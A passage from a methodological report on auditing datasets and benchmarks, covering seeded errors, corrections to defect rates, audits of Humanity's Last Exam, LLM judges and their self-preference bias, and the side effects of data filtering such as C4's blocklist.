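To measure what a whole panel misses, someone has to know where some of the defects are. An organiser outside the panel can scatter seeded errors among the real items in the sample and count how many the panel finds. If it finds 28 of 40, its sensitivity is 70%, with a margin of error of 14 points. The organiser then removes the seeded errors from both the count and the dataset.

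The result is reliable only to the extent that the seeded errors resemble real ones. Moving the Anglo-Zanzibar War to 1986 would test whether a reviewer is paying attention, while replacing Khalid with Hamoud would test whether she checks who was in the palace. People who invent errors may well make them too easy, so it is better to reuse real defects that an earlier audit confirmed, or to copy their pattern into other items. The organiser should also keep seeded errors fairly scarce, because reviewers who find a defect on every page may search harder than they would in ordinary data. Auditors can test software reviewers in the same way.

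To measure false alarms, the panel needs items already judged sound as well as seeded errors. Items with a verdict settled in advance, whether defective or sound, are called gold items. Gold verdicts can be wrong, and if one in ten is, a reviewer who judges every item correctly will score 90%.

A panel that makes its own gold items will look more accurate than it is. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* reports that two experts agreed on only 59% of 210 Reddit posts, with a kappa of 0.34. After adjudication, one expert matched the final labels on 77% of posts and the other on 83%, but their own judgements had helped to decide those labels.

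Repeat review takes less preparation. A reviewer judges some items again several weeks later, in a different order and without seeing her first answers. If she often changes her mind, either the rubric is vague or she was careless, and there is little point in comparing her verdicts with anyone else's. Consistent verdicts alone aren't evidence of accuracy, because she may have repeated her mistakes.

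A second independent panel gives a broader test. If it judges the same items with the same rubric, any differences come from the reviewers. If it draws a new sample, it also tests the sampling, but some of the difference will be due to chance. The organisers should recruit the second panel elsewhere and not show it the first panel's results. Even then, two panels that use the same reference books may make the same mistakes.

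### From a flag rate to a defect rate

Once auditors have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the share of items the panel flagged. Flags come from defective items that the panel caught and sound items that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

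Suppose a panel flags 4% of items, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected prevalence is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.01/0.67, or about 1.5%. A dataset of 10,000 items would contain about 149 defective ones, and the panel would flag 104 of them. It would also flag 296 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of its 400 flags would be false alarms.

The correction is very sensitive to the specificity when defects are rare:

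| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 2.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.3% |

A change of one percentage point in specificity can double the estimated prevalence or reduce it to zero, while a change of ten points in sensitivity barely affects it. An even lower specificity makes the estimate negative, which happens when reviewers raise false alarms less often in the audit than in the test, as Gemini evidently did on the final MeditronFO sample. To estimate a specificity of 0.97 to within one point, auditors would need about 1,100 items they know to be sound.

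A safer method is to have an adjudicator check every flag. If she correctly dismisses all the false alarms in the example, 104 confirmed defects remain, or 1.04% of the items. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.70 again gives 1.5%, but the result no longer depends on a precise estimate of specificity. Checking the 400 flags from 10,000 items is also much less work than preparing 1,100 reliable gold items.

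### When reviewers mark words

Agreement is usually lower when reviewers mark faulty words instead of whole items, because they may notice the same error but mark different stretches of text. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reports that several projects marking details in medical papers had this problem, since two annotators could choose a longer and a shorter phrase and both be right. Kappa is hard to apply to marked text because nobody can count the spans that both reviewers left unmarked, so studies tend to use F1.

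In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers mark errors in 496 one-line hotel summaries written by language models. Two people compared each summary with the hotel's description and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against it. The table compares the two sets of marks.

| Hotel descriptions | F1, same place and same error type | F1, same place only |
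|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Longer | 0.20 | 0.34 |

These are low scores even under the looser rule. The study had run three pilots, restricted the work to native English speakers with good approval ratings, and offered a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check was a summary of a Dubai hotel that mentioned views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed. In an earlier round, where people only had to choose a category for a whole summary, about two thirds passed a similar check.

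Experts from the hotel-booking company then examined 60 of the marked spans, 20 for each error type, and found no error in 32 of them. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions, probably because workers who couldn't find a fact quickly assumed it was missing. But agreement was also higher with longer descriptions. The differences are modest and the expert sample is small, but the results fit the idea that people who make the same mistake will agree with each other.

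Capture-recapture would have given a badly wrong estimate here. The two sets for the longer descriptions contained 176 and 154 marks, with roughly 56 in common. The formula would give a total of about 480 errors, including some 200 that everyone had missed, when the main problem was that many of the marks weren't errors.

The experts' check was more useful than the agreement scores because it also covered how serious the errors were. Of the 28 real errors, the experts expected 13 to cause no complaints and 13 to cause complaints without claims for compensation. Only two were serious enough to risk a compensation claim or damage the company's reputation.

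### Four audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions for language models, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Published estimates of its error rate differ widely, although the auditors all checked much the same questions.

The way questions were chosen for *Humanity's Last Exam* probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. Its makers accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps all 50 questions with a wrong key but only 190 sound ones, so the error rate rises to 21%. Human review might have removed many of these, but reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti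 and colleagues, 2025).

The makers also had experts work through samples of 200 questions, and put the experts' rate of disagreement with the final public set at 15.4%. With 200 questions, the margin of error is 5 points. They then invited the public to report faulty questions. systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* dates the end of this programme to 21 March 2025 and the final version of the test to 3 April. Scale AI says the makers used a backup pool to replace some questions they had removed because they were easy to look up. Early figures may therefore refer to a slightly different set.

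In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for scientific research, published a less favourable result. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers, according to the published literature, in about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that passed, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

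The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% when counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer. They also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), separately examined the question, answer and written solution of each of the 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each part, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the other items that looked repairable, and an adjudicator chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired items and left 689 uncertain.

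| Audit | Questions covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, before release | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Answers that were wrong or misleading according to the literature | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, re-review | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | About 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
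| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any fault in the question, answer or solution | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

Most of the gap between the makers and FutureHouse disappears if one dissenter is enough to flag a question. Some of the rest may come from the evidence each side used. An expert who solves a question herself may make the same assumption as its author, while a literature search can turn up a paper that contradicts them both. But that paper could be wrong or apply only under other conditions, so a search may overcount errors.

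The rate also depends on the subject. Biology has many exceptions and disputed findings, so its rate shouldn't be applied to the mathematics questions, and the 15.4% rate for all subjects shouldn't be applied to biology.

Repaired and uncertain items make up 73% of HLE-Verified, but not all of them have wrong answers. Many repairs changed only the written solution, which most users of the test never see. Others corrected real errors, such as a medical question that placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, in the wrong part of the brainstem. Items were often left uncertain because of the reviewers' own limits. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers that hadn't passed outright were uncertain rather than wrong.

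The figures for answers alone are easier to compare. Among the biology and medicine items that didn't pass outright, 38% had a wrong answer. Across the whole test, 73% of items didn't pass outright. If that share was the same in biology and medicine, about 28% of all the answers in that category would be wrong, which is very close to FutureHouse's result. The share may well have differed by subject, though.

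Models scored much higher after the repairs. On items where the question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. This is evidence that many of the old answers were wrong, but it isn't independent, because Zhai and colleagues had also used models' answers to look for faults and suggest repairs. They don't report how often their two expert teams agreed, which would have helped readers judge the repairs.

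Together, the audits leave little doubt that HLE's biology and chemistry answers are too unreliable to serve as gold items without further checking. Even the lowest estimated error rate for those subjects is close to one in five.

As with HLE, the estimated error rate for FrontierMath rose with closer inspection. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, expert-written mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimate as 7–10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. That share may include less serious errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the May figure,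 but both are far above the original estimate.

### What an audit report must state

Most of the confusion about HLE comes from percentages quoted without their definitions. A report on the 500 posts could avoid this by defining its percentages in a few lines. The details below are invented and assume that an adjudicator upheld the flags on six of the ten flagged posts.

| What to state | Example |
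|---|---|
| Dataset and sample | 500 posts, drawn at random from the two million in version 1.2 |
| Reviewers | Two native speakers who study online extremism and passed a 30-item test |
| Rule | The full definition of hate speech; a post counts if the adjudicator upholds either reviewer's flag |
| Verdicts before discussion | Both flagged 2, each alone flagged 4, neither flagged 490 |
| Confirmed defects | 6 posts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.4–2.6%) |
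| Evidence about misses | The panel found 28 of 40 seeded errors, so the true rate may be nearer 1.7% |
| Unresolved or skipped items | None |

If the auditors sampled several strata, they should give the counts for each. They should also say whether they made or sold the dataset, and publish the individual verdicts wherever privacy and copyright allow.

Auditors who choose items that already look suspicious need to be careful about which denominator they use for the error rate. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU. They found wrong answer keys for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, which is 91% of the disputed questions but 1.2% of all the questions they ran. The 1.2% is a minimum because some undisputed questions may also have wrong keys.

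In their account of the audit behind Soro, the Tajik school chatbot, Liashkov and colleagues report a "low defect rate" without giving the rate itself, the exact sample size or any measure of agreement between reviewers. Readers can't tell whether "low" means one example in 400 or one in 20. The reviewers also judged teaching style, so the defects could be anything from wrong dates in a history lesson to slightly stiff phrasing.

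## Language models as reviewers beside the panel

A panel may review only a few hundred items in the time a language model takes to process an entire dataset, so many projects use both. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to review items by a rubric, screens every item. People then review the items it rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. Reviewing the rejected items lets people restore sound ones that the judge flagged by mistake. Most accepted items are fine, but reviewing some of them is the only way to find out what the judge misses.

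### Why people must read accepted items

Suppose a language model screens 100,000 translations and flags 10,000 as defective. Reviewers read all 10,000 and find that 6,000 are defective and 4,000 are false alarms. To estimate how many defects the model missed, they also read a random 400 of the translations it didn't flag, as they would after a keyword search. Of these, 36 (9%) are defective.

| Part of the dataset | Items | Read by people | Estimated defects |
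|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the judge | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Accepted by the judge | 90,000 | 400 | 8,100 (5,600–10,600) |
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 10,400 | 14,100 |

The judge's sensitivity is 6,000 out of 14,100, or about 43%. Without the 400 extra readings, the auditors would have reported a defect rate of 6% instead of 14%, and repairing every item the judge rejected would have left most of the defects unrepaired. A sensitivity this low is realistic, since GPT-5.2 on EU20's translation errors and MeditronFO's two judges on factual errors did little better.

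Even a low error rate among accepted items can leave many errors in a large dataset. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, used fixed rules and an LLM judge to score 48,600 answers from 20 models. People checked 1,022 borderline cases and changed at least part of the score for 186 (18.2%). They also checked 300 routine answers that had not been marked for review, and changed the scores of 22 (7.3%). If those 300 were typical, about 3,500 routine answers had a wrong score, nearly 20 times the number found in the borderline group.

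### One model as translator and judge

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes a corpus of about 2.83 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat made by translating English documents into 22 Indian languages. For the twelve main languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, both translated the documents and judged the results.

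As judge, Gemma compared each translation with its English source, marked faulty passages under a rubric modelled on MQM, and gave a score from 0 to 100. Translations that scored at least 75 entered the corpus. Gemma rewrote the others using its own comments and scored them again, and the team dropped any that still scored below 75. In the end, about 95% of the English text had an accepted translation. The share accepted at the first attempt ranged from 57% for Kannada to 93% for Hindi.

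People checked very little of this. An initial review covered 92 Hindi documents, and later reviews found leftover English words and inconsistent technical terms. The paper gives no defect rate for any of these reviews and says their coverage is not yet comparable across languages. The Hindi part contains about 172 million documents in Hindi's usual script. Even if all 92 had been clean, the rule of three would allow for defects in up to 3.3% of them, or 5.6 million documents.

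Hindi was also probably one of the easier languages. In an early sample, software found text in an unexpected script in 0.4% of Hindi documents, compared with 30% in Kannada and 41% in Odia. Some of that text may have belonged there, but the gap is large enough that a good result in Hindi would be weak evidence of one in Kannada or Odia.

The team also tested the judge with seeded errors, changing names and numbers, leaving out information, reversing meanings and mixing in other languages. The judge was weakest at noticing omissions and leftover English, so the team revised its prompts. The paper doesn't give detection rates, so readers can't use the test to estimate how many defects remain. The results do suggest checking for omissions and leftover English, especially since human reviewers independently found the latter. The rewriting step relies on the judge's comments, so it can't be counted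 on to fix errors the judge misses, such as an omitted clause.

Average scores can also hide a specific fault. The translator was supposed to keep the digits 0–9 in equations and code, but it sometimes replaced them with Hindi numerals. Removing one instruction from the prompt reduced these errors in a test from 1,012 to 607, yet the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. A simple program that searches equations for Hindi numerals is a better check for this fault than a general score.

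For the other ten languages, a specialised model translated and Gemma judged. The team has not yet established how well Gemma's scores agree with native speakers' judgements in these languages. Gemma may well be a poor judge of Bodo, because it translated poorly into Bodo when the team tested it. It scored 19.5 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 44.0 for a specialised system. In Hindi the two were close, at 55.5 and 58.1.

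The corpus is still useful for training. A model trained on a mixture that included it scored 8 points higher on translated school mathematics problems than one trained on a mixture of existing public corpora, though this difference doesn't measure how many documents are faulty.

### The fuller check of the project's test sets

The same project also translated English test sets, and native speakers checked these much more thoroughly. Leading language models translated the items and judged the translations, with a pass mark of 98 instead of 75. The judge passed 89.8% of items at first, and 48.5% of the rest after correction. Native speakers then read every item that still failed and a random 20% of those that had passed.

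They judged 26.9% of the accepted items invalid. Of the items the judge had rejected, 54.8% needed changes, so nearly half were acceptable. In a set of 1,000 items, these rates would mean roughly the following:

| | Items | Faulty according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 947 | 255 |
| Rejected by the judge | 53 | 29 |

Reading only the rejected translations would therefore have uncovered about one in ten of the faulty ones. The team included the reviewers' corrections in the released test sets. But four fifths of the accepted translations were never read by a human, and if the sample was typical, about a quarter of those are still faulty.

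Edit rates and validity judgments varied widely by language. Reviewers edited 82.0% of the Punjabi items but only 35.2% of the Odia ones. They judged 95.9% of Nepali items valid, compared with 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil. The Nepali reviewers also edited 60.3% of items, so many of their edits must have been improvements to translations that were already valid. The paper doesn't report agreement between reviewers, and some of the variation may come from differences in how strict they were.

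The 26.9% figure is a good reason to give the training corpus the same kind of check, but it is not the corpus's error rate, because the corpus had different texts and a different pass mark. Reading 400 random documents in each of the 22 languages would take 8,800 readings and give a defect rate for each language with a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points.

### Cultural errors that models miss

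A judge can be fluent in a language and still miss what a local reader would notice. *JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 model-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one example, a story set in Indonesia describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Two native speakers and two models independently marked errors in each text. The dataset contains only the 7,470 marked errors that the people who checked them agreed were errors.

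The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of its own marks matched a confirmed error, which gives an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 was close behind at 0.50. Among the errors that people had marked, no judge found more than 48%. The six best judges did much better on some kinds of error than on others:

| Kind of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36–72% |
| Wrong facts about a culture | 38–69% |
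| Wrong connotation | 25–55% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and current ones may find more errors. Examples in the prompt can also help. Giving the judge Gemma-4-31B definitions and examples of every kind of error raised the share it found from 34% to 39%, though more of its marks were wrong. When the prompt included examples of only the two plainest kinds, the judge found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories. An auditor who wants a judge to find subtle errors should therefore include examples of them in the prompt.

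People also missed many errors. They marked an average of 2.3 per text, while the final dataset contains about seven per text. Most of the confirmed errors therefore seem to be ones that the models marked and people then accepted. This is a strong argument for using both kinds of reviewer, as long as people did not agree with the models too readily.

### Errors that people made

Models can also find mistakes in labels that people wrote. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They ran four models, each with several prompts, on 160 items per dataset and combined the answers. Whenever the combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the item without seeing either, then discussed any items they disagreed on.

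| Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Models right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In three of the four datasets, the original label was right more often than the models, so automatically accepting the models' answers would have added more errors than it fixed. But the disagreements between models and labels were an excellent guide to where experts should look. The models' confidence was also useful, since they were right more than two thirds of the time when they gave their answer a probability above 95%. The models tested, including GPT-4 and the small Llama 3, are old, so newer ones may be right more often.

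The error rates are minimum estimates, because the experts didn't check items where the models agreed with the label. If an annotator and the models misread a sentence in the same way, the experts would not have seen the wrong label. Having them check a random sample of the agreed items would close this gap.

### A pass rate of 98.4%

Some projects use a language model instead of a human panel. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) translated English questions into languages including Wolof, Aymara and Luganda to train a model that decides when to use a translation tool. They report 98.4% "fidelity", as judged by Claude Opus, for 2,289 items in 16 languages with little online text. They acknowledge that the only human evaluation was their own spot-checks.

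The figure is less impressive than it sounds because Claude's task was fairly easy. Claude was prompted to check whether each text was in the right language, whether the answer had the right format, and whether the English original "relates to" the translation. A translation that changes "at least five" to "at most five" still relates to its original. Claude was also told to read the items directly in each language, although according to the same paper, LLM judges can't reliably verify text in such languages. For that reason, the team had used back-translation in its own production checks.

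Claude flagged about 37 items. The defect rate would be 1.6% if it caught every defect and raised no false alarms, but 6.5% if it caught only a quarter of them. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true rate, but native speakers of a few of the languages could find out by reading some accepted items. Seeded errors would give a rough estimate even for languages without an available reader.

### Judges that pass their own mistakes

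A further problem arises when a judge reviews text that it wrote itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges on tasks where a program could check the truth, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly said it had met them:

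self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tasks, the ratio was 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 reflects how rarely it wrongly passed other models' code. On a test of following simple instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were statistically significant. A majority vote by five judges from different model families reduced the bias on this test but did not remove it.

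The ratio doesn't show why a judge passes its own mistakes. The judge may favour its own style, or it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating these causes by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on wrong answers from an equally capable model. If the judge passes both equally often, the likely cause is the difficulty of the question.

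The explanations call for different remedies. Hiding who wrote an item can help with favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. The judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

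Hiding a translation's author from the judge does not prevent the two from sharing errors. Suppose a translator gets 10% of idioms wrong. A judge that independently catches 80% of the mistakes will leave 2% of idioms wrong, but a judge that misreads the same idioms will leave nearly all 10%. The Indic corpus could have this problem because Gemma judged its own translations. The corpus's makers mention possible self-preference as a reason for caution about the scores. Using a judge from another company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges also favour models that function similarly to themselves.

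Self-preference doesn't appear in every project. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge answers without telling it which model had written each one, then had GPT-4.1 rejudge 32,400 of them. GPT-4.1 was more lenient overall. If Claude Haiku had been favouring other Claude models, their scores should have risen least after the switch to GPT-4.1, but the GPT models' scores rose least.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

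Reviewers who see a language model's verdict may adopt it instead of reaching their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on 200 quotes from each of two collections, with five annotators per quote. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, in one version with a note that they came from AI. Annotators often took the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Models also scored better against the assisted labels. An audit that compares a model's verdicts with those of reviewers who have already seen them will therefore probably overestimate the model's accuracy.

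The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues judged without seeing either label, so neither could influence their judgment. In *JuICE*, by contrast, people decided whether to keep errors that a model had already marked, so they may have confirmed some that they would not have objected to unprompted.

Organisers can easily hide the judge's verdict at first by mixing accepted and rejected items in one list, without labels, and having reviewers record their own verdicts before the judge's comments appear. The comments are still worth showing afterwards, because they may point to a missing clause the reviewer overlooked. If she then changes her mind, the form should keep both of her verdicts.

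### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

Some projects want to give a model one of the panel's seats. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs a set of items with at least three human labels each, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the three, using Krippendorff's alpha.
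3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a set margin.

The usual margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If alpha among the human annotators is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, and alpha must stay above 0.67 after the replacement. Two earlier tests required the same people to label every item, so they could not be used on 11 of the 20 datasets in the study. The new test allows different people to label different items, and about 100 items are often enough.

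Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate speech dataset. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, and auditors should test models separately on each language and type of defect.

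One dataset of photographs also had known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This suggests that the test works well when people mostly get the answer right.

Testing a model by its agreement with human annotators is less informative when the annotators miss errors. A model that makes the same mistakes as they do may pass, while one that finds errors most of them overlook may fail because its correct flags lower the agreement. In a task like checking medical answers, where first readers accepted many sections that experts later judged wrong, auditors should compare the model with adjudicated verdicts. The test is also unreliable when annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, even random labels could pass once alpha, a measure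 of that agreement, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Small random samples also contain too few rare defects to test the model well. If 1% of items contain hate speech, a random sample of 100 will include about one, and the test result will depend almost entirely on how people and the model label that item. Auditors need a sample with several dozen confirmed defects, and should report both the test result and how many of those defects the model finds.

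## Repairing and documenting the dataset after the audit

After the audit, the dataset's makers have a list of confirmed defects and an estimate of how many more are in the items nobody reviewed. They can correct a defective item, drop it, tag it, change the process that made it, or publish a warning.

| Option | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the item | A wrong date in an otherwise useful text | The correction contains a new error |
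| Drop the item | A page of product codes | Sound or rare text goes with it |
| Tag the item | An insult that a hate speech filter needs to learn from | Users ignore the tag |
| Change the process | Many faults with one cause, such as a bad prompt | The new process makes new faults |
| Publish a warning | Data that other people have already downloaded | Few of them read it |

Correcting items by hand preserves the most text, but at five minutes each, 100,000 corrections would take more than 8,000 hours. Software can do some of this work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed or redacted unwanted content across the training data for the language model Beam. Redaction blanks out a detail such as a phone number and keeps the rest of the document. A language model can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *When Should We Introduce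 Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites a study in which this made models much more robust after later fine-tuning. But the rewritten text must also be checked, because rewriting can introduce errors, as it did in the medical texts mentioned at the start.

Tagging faulty text lets users decide whether to exclude it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a new edition of OSCAR, one of the corpora in the 2021 web audit, with annotations that users can filter by. When many faults have one cause, changing the process that produced them often takes the least work, as when clinicians rewrote the prompts for MeditronFO.

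### Reaching the items nobody read

Suppose a dataset contains a million Swahili paragraphs, 12.5% of which have a factual error, and a panel finds all 50 of the paragraphs with errors in its sample of 400. Correcting those 50 would leave about 124,950 paragraphs with errors in the dataset.

The makers can correct many more paragraphs by searching the dataset for errors like those the panel found. Suppose 20,000 paragraphs contain *saa tisa*, the phrase that the translation model wrongly used for nine o'clock. The phrase is wrong in the 12,000 paragraphs where the English source has nine o'clock, but right in the 8,000 where it has three o'clock. A script that changed every *saa tisa* to *saa tatu* would therefore introduce 8,000 new errors, which a script could avoid by checking the English first. Both scripts would miss times written with a numeral, such as *saa 9*.

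An error like the wrong sultan is harder to deal with, because factual errors rarely share a phrase that software can search for. The makers can have a language model screen the unread items, or they can check whether the errors come mostly from one source or prompt. If so, dropping everything from that source or prompt is quick but may discard a lot of sound text.

Another approach is to score every item for risk and drop a fixed share. *DataShield* (2026) tested this on 10,000 examples from two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, because fine-tuning on such data can weaken a model's safety training. Dropping the riskiest 20% made the models safer, but some were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. A fixed share can also remove many harmless items. If only 2% of a dataset were harmful, at least nine in ten of the items removed by a 20% cut would be harmless.

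### What a blocklist removed from C4

The best-known example of a filter with side effects is the one used to build C4, an English web corpus related to mC4. C4's makers dropped every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally written to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without the filter and examined the documents it had removed.

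The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

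The team also used software to estimate each document's dialect:

| Estimated dialect | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These figures are approximate because the dialect-detection software was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. The blocklist was not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring everything the blocklist removed would raise that to only about 0.11%.

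The blocklist was more likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientation than those mentioning race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was the kind of text the blocklist was meant to catch, but the blocklist also removed a good deal of harmless text about a minority.

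Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists and ask dataset makers to document what they exclude. A panel can help by reading a few hundred of the items a filter would remove, grouped by dialect or topic, before anyone deletes them.

### The argument for keeping some toxic text

Even an accurate toxicity filter can have drawbacks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on data filtered to different degrees. The models trained on data most heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. Filtering for quality, by contrast, improved performance even when it removed more than a tenth of the data.

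Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping some toxic text in pretraining in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on the ToxiGen test.

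| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the one that hadn't, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Strong steering still made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

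The models had only about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models may behave differently. Some of the benefits are also uncertain. With strong steering, attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with only 200 attack prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also report results for tagging, which means labelling each training text with a toxicity score and then asking the model for non-toxic text. Tagging gave ToxiGen scores of 19 to 22, about as good as strong steering of the clean model, but barely helped on a second test.

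Other evidence supports removing unsafe examples. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small proportion of them to the training data made all three models tested less safe. The largest model's rate of unsafe responses rose from 62% to 86% on one test and from 56% to 60% on another. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that safety filtering did not consistently reduce image quality. But later fine-tuning undid some of the filtering's benefit, even when it used only safe images.

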